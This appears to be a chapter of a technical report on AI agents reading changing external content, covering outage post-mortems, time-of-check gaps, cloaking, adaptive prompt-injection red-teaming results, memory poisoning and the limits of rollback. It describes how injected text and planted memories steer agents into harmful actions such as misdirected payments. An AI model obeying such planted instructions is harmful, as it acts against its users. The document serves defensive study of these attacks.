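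Google Cloud had an outage in 2025 because of a fault that a careful release had not exposed. The outage did not involve AI agents, but its cause was live content that a program read while running. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's full incident report in its outage notice, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks each request to Google's services against the customer's permissions and usage limits, which it reads from a database of policies. On May 29, Google added code for extra checks on usage limits and released it region by region, so that engineers could catch a fault in one region before it reached the others. But the faulty part ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change, and nobody had made one yet, so the release reached every region without that code ever running.

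Two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database. Google had released the Service Control code gradually, but the database copied the policy change around the world within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, had no code to handle them, and crashed repeatedly.

Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They had included a switch for turning off the new code, and within 40 minutes they had used it everywhere. One of the largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully, because many copies of Service Control restarting at once overloaded the database.

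Customers would have had a much harder time seeing the cause. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, describes steady permission errors at Spotify. Fitbit returned errors in some places and worked normally in others. Google did not post its first public notice for about an hour, because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

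According to Google, it would have caught the fault in staging if the new code had been behind a feature flag. This is plausible, and a flag would have limited the damage if the unusual policy had arrived while the feature was on only for Google's internal projects. But if the policy had arrived after Google turned the feature on everywhere, the code would have been just as untested and the crash just as wide. Google also promised to release data changes in stages and watch for problems along the way, which addresses the cause more directly.

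### Checks made during a task

An agent can avoid relying on an old test by checking the content just before acting, but the content may still change between the check and the action. This interval is called a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, a term from work on operating systems. For example, a program might confirm that it has permission to write to a file, and another program might swap the file before the write. Operating systems can often prevent this by combining the check and the action into one step that nothing can interrupt. Agents usually have no such step, and their gaps are longer because the model needs time to decide what to do next.

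*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, groups these timing gaps with permissions that outlast their purpose and tool descriptions that change after approval. In all of them, a program checks something once and keeps trusting it. Rashidi notes that researchers have mostly studied timing gaps and MCP tools separately, although the weakness is the same. The main difference is how long the trust lasts, which is seconds for a click and possibly months for an approved tool.

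In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied what can change between one tool call and the next. They built TOCTOU-Bench, which has 66 tasks in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office software. In a task of this kind, an agent might find a free hour in a shared calendar, but someone else could take it before the agent books it. They judged by hand that 56 of the tasks allowed such a problem. They did not stage attacks, so their results don't show how often an agent would come to harm.

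They tried three countermeasures, using GPT-4o as the model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of flawed plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected 25% of the flawed sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. Merging risky pairs into single operations shortened the gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the messaging tasks. With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing the flaw fell from 12% to 8%.

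On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight to five, which could easily be chance. The paper also doesn't explain why 55 plans had the flaw when so few executed runs did. The shorter gap is the more convincing result. The merged operation is fast because the model no longer interprets the first result before the second call. That works for a simple rule, such as booking the hour if it is free, but not for a decision that needs judgement.

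A web page can also change within a single step, between the moment an agent sees it and the moment it clicks. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage, where an advert may load late and take the place of the link the agent has chosen, so that the agent opens the advert instead. A person would notice the page move, but a model typically takes 5 to 15 seconds to plan a step and works from the earlier view.

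Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they built and five real websites. All ten failed when a value on the page changed. In one case, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning its purchase. All ten also failed when something expired, such as a one-time login code. Seven failed when the layout moved. The other three chose buttons by their identity in the page's code instead of their position on the screen, so a click either reached the right button or did nothing.

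Telling an agent in its prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The researchers then gave one of the agents, a sample program from OpenAI, a monitor that recorded changes to the page during planning and cancelled the click if it found any. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the monitor, but in none with it over ten runs of each case. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click.

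Shortening the gap greatly reduces the risk from ordinary changes, which happen independently of the agent's timing. If a page changes at random about once a minute, the chance of a change during a ten-second gap is 1 − *e*^(−10/60), or about 15%. With a gap of 0.13 seconds, it is about 0.2%. An attacker who controls the page could try to time the change, but Jiang and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because planning times vary and the attacker can't see when the model finishes.

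Their perfect score may overstate the monitor's reliability. Even if the 14 cases were a random sample, zero failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. A cancelled click also counts as a success, although the user still has no ticket. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates, such as a new advert, can trigger the monitor too. And it can detect only changes that reach the browser, so it would miss a price increase on the seller's server while the page still displayed the old price.

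### Pages that differ by visitor

A site can also show different content to different visitors at the same time, which is called cloaking. A reviewer may then open a page in a browser and approve text that the agent never receives. *A Whole New World* (2025) argues that agents are especially easy to identify because they resemble one another much more than people's browsers do. Some companies also publish ways to identify their agents.

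In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how often sites treat agents differently. In October 2026, they sent popular sites pairs of requests that differed only in the name the visitor gave, such as the name of an ordinary browser or OpenAI's "ChatGPT-User". They also made repeated browser visits to measure how much each page varied on its own. Without these visits, they would have flagged 7.2% of sites by chance.

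On 4,705 sites, a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User received the same page as a browser 74% of the time, a refusal 21% of the time and an altered page 5% of the time. Most of the alterations were probably not aimed at AI, because a made-up research bot with no connection to an AI company also got altered pages on 2.9% of sites.

After reviewing the candidates by hand, Chen and colleagues found only four sites that sent text to AI visitors alone. Two sent documentation for coding agents, and one sent an introductory note for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent a page containing a bank's sponsored copy. People and Google's search crawler received the page without that copy, so a person checking it for an agent would not have seen the advertising.

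The researchers could only imitate most agents, which affected the results. When they asked Anthropic's real fetcher to retrieve 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation of it, it retrieved 77% of them. The 21% refusal rate therefore probably overstates how often sites refuse a large company's agent. The figure of four sites is more likely too low, because the researchers would have missed any site that altered its page only for requests from a company's real network addresses.

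The refusals may be a bigger practical problem for testers than the hidden text. A tester who runs a homemade copy of an agent may get a block page where the real product gets an article. When Chen and colleagues gave both pages to six open-weight models, the block page led to a materially different answer in nearly every case. A realistic test has to fetch pages under the same name and from the same network as the deployed agent. Even then, a server may choose what to send based on a visitor's history, as Deadbugz did by counting tool calls.

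### Testing with damaged content

Besides testing with the content that exists on release day, developers can use malformed-input testing, which means deliberately giving a program damaged or unusual content, such as a file with missing fields or an extra bracket. For content that a parser reads, this is a good answer to the argument, because testers can create the bad file before anyone publishes one by mistake. A test policy with blank fields would have crashed Google's new code in May, when no real policy could. The same approach could have caught Claude Code's trouble with an odd heading and OpenCode's trouble with a half-written file.

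It is less useful when the content is valid but the program handles it badly over time. To catch LiteLLM's February failure, a test would have had to change the price list while the program was running and then try a new model.

Prose is even harder to test because it has no fixed format for a tester to break. Testers can generate thousands of odd pages, but they have to judge whether the agent behaved properly on each one, which is much harder than noticing a crash.

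### Testing with attackers who adapt

In adaptive red-teaming, people or programs attack the agent, observe the results and revise their attacks. This is a serious reply to the point that attackers don't choose pages at random, and it has exposed weaknesses in many defences that looked strong against fixed attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the 12 try to keep the model on its task by marking the trusted text or repeating the user's request. Fixed attacks had succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

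These attackers had a lot of computing power, and the team recruited over 500 people for a contest, so an ordinary scammer would probably do worse. But later studies with fewer resources found the same pattern on a smaller scale. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their automated attacker only a few attempts and told it only whether each one had worked. A filter that had blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini let 28% of the adapted ones succeed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well on fixed tests. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had picked as vulnerable.

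Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a piece of content said, without naming an action. Developers who test with precise requests may therefore see fewer successful attacks than their users will.

Of the five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero in the GPT-4o-mini tests, only Progent also withstood the adaptive attacker. Progent limits an agent's tool calls to those the user's request requires, which fits the earlier point that a limit on what an agent can do is less sensitive to what it reads. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that researchers have mostly tested such limits on fixed attacks, the method that had made earlier defences look safe.

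Broader tests have since been less encouraging. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) turned three existing tests of agents' usefulness into security tests, covering personal assistants, customer service and command-line work. None of the defences evaluated was consistently both secure and useful. A defence could fall short either by letting attacks through or by getting in the way of legitimate work, so this result doesn't mean that attacks beat every defence.

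Wang and colleagues point out that security tests also become outdated. AgentDojo, a popular one, has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, while Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line skills, went from version 2.0 to 4.0 during 2026. An agent could pass an adaptive test in a setting that no longer looks much like its real work.

The best recent evidence in the defenders' favor comes from tests of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated July 24, reports large gains in resistance to prompt injection and includes tests with adaptive attackers for coding, computer use and browsing. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, no attack on the browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. In a separate test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

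This is much stronger evidence than 129 clean reads of ordinary pages would be, because people or programs were trying to cause a failure. Still, if the scenarios were a random sample, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable. Anthropic's tests normally include its safeguards, so a company using the model without them can't assume the same protection. The browser result also doesn't extend to every kind of task, since the figure on Gray Swan's test was 2.0%.

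Red-teaming may find nothing because the attackers searched badly. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist injections, tested that method with an automated adaptive attacker. In most configurations, the attacker never found a successful attack to learn from. The paper does not treat this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. This is more careful than reporting a success rate of zero, which many readers would have taken as proof of safety.

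A test result also applies only to the model the agent was using at the time. *INFUSE* (2026), which covers 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, found that greater ability did not by itself make a model more resistant, so a developer who switches to a more capable model needs to test again. Old attacks are useful for this, especially those that beat robust models. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a US government analysis of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, found that attacks that had beaten the more robust models often worked on less robust ones, but not the other way round. Rerunning old attacks will show whether the new model is worse at resisting them than the previous one, but it won't reveal new methods.

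### Testing after release

Continuous testing in production means running test tasks against the live content, or watching real tasks for signs of trouble, after the agent's release. Its advantage is that it uses the current content, including changes nobody predicted. It could catch a broken price list, a rewritten tool description or a page that has started blocking the agent.

Whether a scheduled test catches bad content depends on how often the test runs and how long the content lasts. A daily test has only about an 8% chance (2 hours in 24) of running during a two-hour failure like Claude Code's. An hourly test would always run during such a failure, on average half an hour after it began. If 10,000 installations each read the file once a day at random times, about 200 would read the bad version in that half hour, before the test ran. That is far better than finding out from bug reports,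 but it doesn't protect those 200 users.

A test has to encounter the bad content and also recognise the result as wrong. It may never encounter the content if a page differs by visitor. It may also miss the error if the content steers the agent but the result looks normal, as the summary did in the contest's email scenario. Jiang and colleagues suggest having a model compare the outcome of each action with what the user wanted, but they note that its judgement can vary between runs and that every step would need an extra model call. Monitoring also has to keep working when the content breaks everything else, and for some of Google's customers in June 2025 it did not.

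Some companies also have outsiders do this kind of testing. One of Anthropic's system cards lists a live bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, among its tests for prompt injection. Outsiders might try methods that the company's own staff haven't, and the bounty can continue as pages and models change, but it still depends on a friendly researcher finding the weakness before an attacker does.

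If users can correct a mistake, such as a missing price, finding it within an hour is probably good enough. But if the agent has already sent someone's private files to a stranger, a test after release can only limit how many other people are affected.

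## What rollback restores and what it cannot

When people notice that changed content has broken or steered an agent, they usually respond with rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier state. Rollback can refer to restoring the program, restoring the external content it reads, clearing the copies that agents have cached or remembered, or undoing the effects of agents' actions. Doing one of these does not accomplish the others.

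Suppose a company's agent pays invoices using the bank details on each supplier's website. An intruder changes the account number on one supplier's page, and the agent saves the new number in its notes and sends a payment to it. When the company finds out, it reinstalls last month's version of the agent, which reads the same page and gets the same wrong number. The supplier then corrects the page, but the agent still has the intruder's number in its notes. After someone deletes the note, the next payment goes to the right account, but the first is still missing. The bank may be able to recover it. If the company had started with the bank, it could have recovered the money and then lost the next payment in the same way.

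| What someone restores | How | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| The program | Reinstall an earlier version | The live content it reads |
| The external content | Publish the earlier text again | Copies that agents fetched in the meantime |
| Cached or remembered copies | Clear the cache, delete the memory | Actions the agent has already taken |
| Effects of actions | Reverse them or make up for them | Whatever other people have learned or done since |

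Reinstalling an earlier version of Claude Code could not help users in January 2026, because the earlier version read the same changelog. Even when the fault is in the program, rollback depends on having kept the earlier version. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tested an agent after an automatic optimiser had rewritten its standing instructions. Restoring a saved copy of the old instructions brought back the old behaviour, to within the normal variation between runs. When the researchers hid that copy and asked the optimiser to undo the rewrite, the old behaviour did not return.

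An average score is a poor way to check whether such a rollback worked. In the same study, changes to the agent altered the outcome of about one task in six, but the average pass rate barely moved because about as many tasks improved as got worse.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors. On November 18, 2025, a bad data file caused the company's worst outage since 2019, and it published a detailed account the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

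The file lists the traits, or features, that a machine-learning model uses to estimate how likely each request is to come from a bot. Cloudflare generates a new file from a database every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query that builds the file then began returning duplicate entries, and the file grew from about 60 features to more than 200. The software that routes traffic could accept at most 200. Its newer version had no code to handle the resulting error, so visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. Cloudflare's account dates the start of the failures to both 11:20 and 11:28, and ThousandEyes (2025) detected them from about 11:30.

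The database change was going out gradually, so each run produced a good or bad file depending on which part of the database handled the query. Cloudflare's network recovered when a good file arrived and failed again with the next bad one. Restoring a good file is therefore not enough if an automatic process can replace it a few minutes later.

At 13:05, before it restored the file, Cloudflare moved two of its services to an earlier version of the routing software. This reduced the damage but did not end it, because the earlier version read the same file and had a milder form of the same problem. Customers on the earlier version saw no error pages, but every request received a bot score of zero, so a website that blocked likely bots could have turned away real visitors.

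By 13:37, the team was confident that the file was the cause. At 14:24, it stopped creating and distributing new files and finished testing an old one. It then put the old file into the distribution queue and forced the routing software to restart, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing again. By then every part of the database was producing bad files, so the next update would have overwritten the good copy if the team had not stopped new files.

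Cloudflare took about two hours to identify the file as the cause. Once it stopped the updates, replacing the file took about six minutes. Some services had entered a bad state and still needed restarting, and a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard until about 15:30. Cloudflare declared everything normal at 17:06, more than two and a half hours after it had restored the file.

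### Computers that could not receive the correction

In an older example, CrowdStrike quickly corrected its faulty update of July 2024, but most of the repair work remained. The company's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack. Customers could stay one or two versions behind on the program itself, but they had much less control over "Rapid Response Content", data that CrowdStrike sent separately to help the program detect new threats.

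CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released an update of this data at 04:09 UTC on July 19. A bug in a checking tool had let the update through. The update supplied 21 input fields to a program that expected 20, and the mismatch made the program read memory it should not have. Part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer.

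CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes after releasing it, and computers that came online after that were unaffected. But more than eight million devices had already crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

A computer that crashed during startup might not stay on long enough to download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) told customers to reboot, preferably with a wired connection, which would get the computer online faster than Wi-Fi. If the computer crashed again, someone had to repair it by hand, and an encrypted disk could also require a recovery key. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on July 22. By July 29, about 99% of its Windows installations were back online, which was close to normal because the number varies by about 1% from week to week.

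Unlike Claude Code's changelog, CrowdStrike's content had disabled the machines that needed the correction. For cloud machines, the company suggested restoring a snapshot from before 04:09 as one option. This brings back a working machine but discards anything saved since the snapshot.

### How long a bad copy lasts

Agents that fetch content on a schedule don't see a correction until their next fetch. Suppose 10,000 agents each fetch their instructions every four hours, at times spread evenly, and a bad version is online for 30 minutes. About 42 agents fetch the file each minute, so the number that receive the bad version is:

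10,000 × 30/240 = 1,250

The same formula (number of agents × time online ÷ interval) works whenever the bad version is online for no longer than one interval. If it stays up longer, every agent gets it.

The correction has no immediate effect on those 1,250 agents. The earliest fetched the file just as the bad version appeared and won't fetch it again until three and a half hours after the correction. The last fetched it just before the correction and keeps it for nearly four more hours. In total, the agents hold the bad version for 5,000 hours, about 94% of them after the publisher has fixed the file. A publisher who checks the address after the fix would see only the correct text.

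| Fetch interval | Agents that receive the bad version | Longest time an agent keeps it after the correction | Total time across all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10,000 | Nearly 30 minutes | 5,000 hours |
| 4 hours | 1,250 | Nearly 4 hours | 5,000 hours |
| 24 hours | About 208 | Nearly 24 hours | 5,000 hours |

The total is the same in every row because a shorter interval exposes more agents for less time each. Which interval is safer depends on the kind of harm. If a wrong price makes each agent lose a little money every hour, the total loss is the same, but the short interval ends the problem sooner. If each agent does something harmful once, as soon as it reads the file, the short interval causes eight times as much harm as the four-hour one. Moltbook's periodic fetch was closer to the second case, since its agents fetched the file to follow it immediately.

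Real agents' fetches are less evenly spread than this calculation assumes. If all the agents fetched on the hour, a mistake that was live for 30 minutes could reach all of them or none. The calculation also assumes that an agent drops the old text when it fetches the new one, but an agent with a memory may keep it.

### Injected text in an agent's memory

An instruction that gets into an agent's saved notes can outlast the page it came from. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) showed that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models store false memories about a user. The models could retrieve and use those memories after the original text was gone.

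Cutting an agent's context back to an earlier point removes text that exists only in that context, but not notes the agent has already saved elsewhere. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats what an agent has learned as always possible to roll back because a program can make this kind of cut. Routine memory maintenance doesn't reliably remove saved notes either. *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that malicious instructions could survive when a memory system shortened its records, summarised them or ranked which ones to load. The agent could still seem useful on normal tasks, so its owner might have no reason to look for the instructions.

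Businesses have tried something similar for marketing. Microsoft (2026) studied links to AI assistants that had appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts to plant recommendations in the assistants' memory. They came from 31 companies in fields including health and finance, and one company sold security products. Many of the links sat behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

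The text arrives as the user's own message, so this is not quite indirect prompt injection, but it has the same effect on memory. If the company later removes the button, any recommendation the assistant has saved stays in memory until the user finds and deletes it. Microsoft advises people to review their saved memories, but someone who clicked a button weeks earlier may not connect it with the advice they are getting now.

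Microsoft counted attempts to write to assistants' memories but didn't measure how many worked. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in its own Copilot. The harms it describes, such as a company choosing the wrong supplier, are hypothetical. The report is good evidence that ordinary businesses want to write to these memories, but weak evidence that they have changed anyone's decisions by doing so.

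Controlled tests give a better idea of how hard clean-up is. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) was designed to track planted content from when an agent saves it to when someone tries to remove it. In one example, a document contains payment instructions that are valid only until June 30. The agent saves the instructions without the date, and in July it sends a payment to an account that is no longer in use.

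The researchers ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. The planted content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and caused the harmful action in 50.3%. The researchers then asked each agent to repair its memory, without saying which entry was bad. Agents removed or neutralised the planted content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but they did so while keeping all the legitimate memories the test required in only 56.1%. An owner who checked only that the bad entry was gone would have missed the loss of legitimate memories.

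The results also varied greatly between setups. With the A-MEM memory system, the rate of complete repairs ranged from 21% to 93% depending on the agent program and the model. The cases were artificial and each ran only once per setup, but differences this large suggest that a repair method that works for one agent may not work for another.

Deleting the original entry can also fail because the agent may have made something else from it. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) lists summaries, cached outputs and learned skills among the things that can remain after their source has changed or gone. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study, SkillJack, in which 80.0% of attacks that worked through a learned skill continued after the researchers deleted the original poisoned records.

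*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a made-up secret, let the memory system write a summary, and then deleted the original record. Asked directly once, a small model revealed the secret about two thirds of the time, while matched agents that had never seen it never produced it. The summary was a word-for-word copy of the records, which makes this result less surprising. In a harder version, only separate pieces of the secret remained, with a public rule for joining them, and three small models still reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases.

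When the researchers also removed or rebuilt every summary that had drawn on the deleted record, the models recovered nothing. But the test had a complete log of which sources each summary drew on, and few real systems are likely to have one.

Even a partial record of sources helps. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways of cleaning a poisoned memory, and the best was to delete everything that came from an untrusted source. This scored 0.64 on the paper's recovery measure, while scanning entries for suspicious content scored 0.036, hardly better than doing nothing. The scanner looked for signs of an attack and leaked passwords, but the planted entries were plausible false statements. The paper was testing its own format for recording sources, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Deleting by source also failed when a bad instruction was inside an otherwise legitimate memory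 from a trusted source. No automatic method could remove the instruction without destroying the useful fact beside it, so the tool sets such entries aside for a person to review.

### Undoing an agent's actions

Cleaning an agent's memory changes what it will do next. Whether anyone can undo what it has already done depends on the action:

- A reversible action has an exact opposite. If an agent edits a private file and the old version still exists, someone can put it back.
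- A compensable action has no exact opposite, but a further action can make up for it to an acceptable degree. A shop can refund a mistaken payment, although the customer was without the money for a few days and there may be a fee.
- An irreversible action has neither. If an agent sends a secret to a stranger, deleting the message doesn't make the stranger forget it.

The same action can move between these groups. A payment may be easy to cancel while the bank is processing it and impossible to recover once the recipient has emptied the account. *Task-State Governance* (2026) classes a completed financial settlement as irreversible for this reason, though a cooperative recipient could still send the money back. Changing a leaked password protects the account from then on but doesn't recover anything an intruder has already copied.

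*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever restores it must already have permission to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A log of the agent's actions may meet only the first condition.

They also classified 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible. MCP's optional labels can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but don't cover how to undo its effects or who has the authority to do so.

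The 57% figure is rough. An AI system helped draft the labels, and when one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 stayed the same. Most of the others changed to a label meaning harder to undo. The count also describes the tools available, not how often agents use them.

In one recovery experiment, an agent edited a text file and a colleague then made a legitimate change to the same file. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. A more careful method compared the versions and tried to remove only the agent's edit. This worked when the agent and the colleague had changed different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the method stopped and left the decision to a person.

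A database test had a similar result. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and removing the table deleted that row too. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compared only the states before and after would have reported a perfect recovery.

Recovery also depended on the browser and on where the text had been typed. After someone closed a tab with unsaved text in a plain form, Chromium and Firefox could restore the text, but the tested version of Safari could not. None of the three restored unsaved text from a richer editor. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to look for problems, so the results are weak evidence of how often recovery fails, but they show that an undo command may work in one situation and lose data in another.

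### Undo systems for agents

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory and state, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. The rarest form was undoing effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion.

Several existing designs borrow from databases, and *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM, from 2025, plans a compensating action for each step when it sets up a task, and runs those actions in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of the agent's actions, and a separate undo agent works back through it when a change makes things worse. POLAR itself looks for a way to reverse the action before the agent acts, and blocks the call if it can't find a good enough one. All of these designs depend on a person or model correctly working out what would reverse each step.

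An agent must also know whether an action happened before it can decide how to recover. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) studied what agents do when a service carries out a request but the confirmation gets lost. For example, an agent renews a subscription for $1,200 and the payment goes through, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. If the agent assumes the payment failed and tries again, the customer pays twice.

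Each trial ran the same task with and without the fault, which showed whether a failing agent couldn't recover or couldn't have done the task anyway. Two small open models completed 83.5% of the fault-free runs. When the fault-free run had succeeded, they recovered from a lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. Agents that retried the action duplicated it in 53.3% of trials.

Newer commercial models did no better. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered about 21% of the time and GLM-5.2 about 22%. An undo log on the agent's side raised the small models' recovery rate only from 42.8% to 43.9%. The log came from EvoUndo, an earlier system by the same researchers, which makes the poor result more believable. But the test used a restricted version that could not query the service to find out what had happened and had no reverse actions prepared.

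Changing the services worked much better. An agent can attach a key to each request so that the service recognises a repeat and ignores it. At first, only three of the 12 services in the test supported this, and the commercial models recovered 33.2% of the time. When the researchers added support to all 12, recovery rose to 97.2% with no duplicates. An agent's developer can't make this change alone, because the companies that run the services have to support it.

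When a fault struck halfway through an action with several steps, retrying never led to recovery in the four tasks tested, with or without the keys. Checking the state of the service before retrying led to recovery in 25.9% of trials, but every recovery was in the same task. In the other three tasks, the agent either could not see the unfinished work or had no suitable way to repair it. With only 12 tasks in the main test and four in this one, the percentages could change a lot in a larger study.

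Many desktop programs offer no general way to return to an earlier state, so an agent that works through the screen with a mouse and keyboard has to find its own way back. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) deliberately led agents off course in Linux and Windows tasks and observed what they did. Recovery required both a matching screen and a restored state from which the remaining steps of the original task worked, because a hidden setting could still differ when the screens matched.

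Agents rarely tried to return to an earlier state unless told to. EvoCUA-32B, the best of the open models tested, recovered less than 1% of the time without prompting. Explicit instructions to restore an earlier state raised recovery by about 18 percentage points on average across the models, but even the strongest models often failed.

More recovery attempts did not clearly lead to more completed tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each figure averages two runs, and the changes are small enough to be chance. Bang and colleagues also found that a poor recovery can cause further mistakes. In one case, the agent continued as though a font menu were open when a terminal window was covering it. An agent that wrongly believes it has undone an error may be worse off than one that continues from its current state.

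The same is true of the person supervising it. *Task-State Governance* proposes an undo screen that shows which steps the program can restore and which it can't, so that the user knows, for example, that undoing a task won't recall an email the agent has sent. The only reliable protection against steps that can't be undone is to limit the agent's authority so that it can't take them.

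## Protective measures and what they cost

Limiting an agent's authority is one of several ways to reduce the harm from changed content. Most of these measures predate AI agents. A sceptic could say that the whole problem is ordinary dependency management, which means knowing what a program relies on, checking each new version before using it, and being able to restore the old one.

### Is this ordinary dependency management?

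The sceptic has a good case. Most of the failures that involved no attacker had well-known remedies. Claude Code could have skipped a heading it couldn't read, and Google could have sent its policy data to one region first. Many of the texts that steer agents, such as tool descriptions and skills, also come from known sources. Adding a sentence to a tool description changes its fingerprint, just as adding a line of code changes a package's. On this view, developers need to manage these files as code rather than documentation.

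After a fingerprint changes, the hard part is judging the new content. A parser can reject a price list with a stray bracket because the bracket breaks the format's rules, but a harmful sentence breaks no such rules. A web page with a supplier's new bank details looks the same whether the supplier or an intruder edited it.

Malicious code, like malicious text, can be valid, so one way engineers catch it is to run a new version in isolation and watch what it does. The results usually carry over to real use, because the same code with the same inputs mostly does the same thing. Testing text this way is less reliable, because the effect of a sentence depends on the model, the user's request and whatever else is in the context. Developers also can't list in advance the pages an agent will open, as they can with the packages in a program.

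The sceptic is therefore right, at least about noticing changes, when the content comes from sources a developer can name in advance. But when an agent finds a page during a task, there is usually no earlier version to compare it with.

### Pinning and fingerprints

Pinning protected some LiteLLM customers in March 2026, when someone published two malicious versions of the software to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python software. The packages stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the probable cause to a compromised security scanner in the company's build process. Customers who ran the official container image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were unaffected because the image pinned its dependencies and did not use the malicious packages.

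Many other installations did not pin a version. In its report on the LiteLLM attack, PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, or about 258,000 in that time. PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest.

LiteLLM reports a much shorter exposure of about 40 minutes. At the normal rate, there would be only 68,000 installations across all versions in that time, so PyPI's figure fits the download count better.

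Pinning a dependency only by name or version number is weaker protection, because it can't reveal that a file has changed. PyPI advises developers to use lock files, which list the exact packages a program needs, and to include a fingerprint for each one.

LiteLLM suffered a second compromise in October 2026. According to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), the container image labels "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to infected images for a time. An operator who took "main-stable" for a fixed version could have received an infected image.

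In October, LiteLLM's own release system built and signed the malicious version. The signature gave no protection because it correctly showed where the file came from. LiteLLM (2026) traced the intrusion to a key that staff had accidentally published in May and never revoked. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the intruder used stolen access tokens both to submit and to approve the malicious packages.

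LiteLLM had strengthened its process after March, and its *Security Townhall Updates* describes plans for isolated build stages and short-lived credentials. Releases normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a device in the company's office. In the week of the intrusion, LiteLLM had relaxed that rule to publish more often, so any two engineers could release a version. The company points out that the intruder had enough access to remove the rule anyway. It took the packages down after about 1 hour 45 minutes and the images after 2 hours 40 minutes, and began revoking all its credentials.

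LiteLLM says its earlier versions were safe, so pinning to any of them would have worked. Pinning protects people who already have a good version from anything that later goes wrong at the publisher, but it doesn't help them choose a good version.

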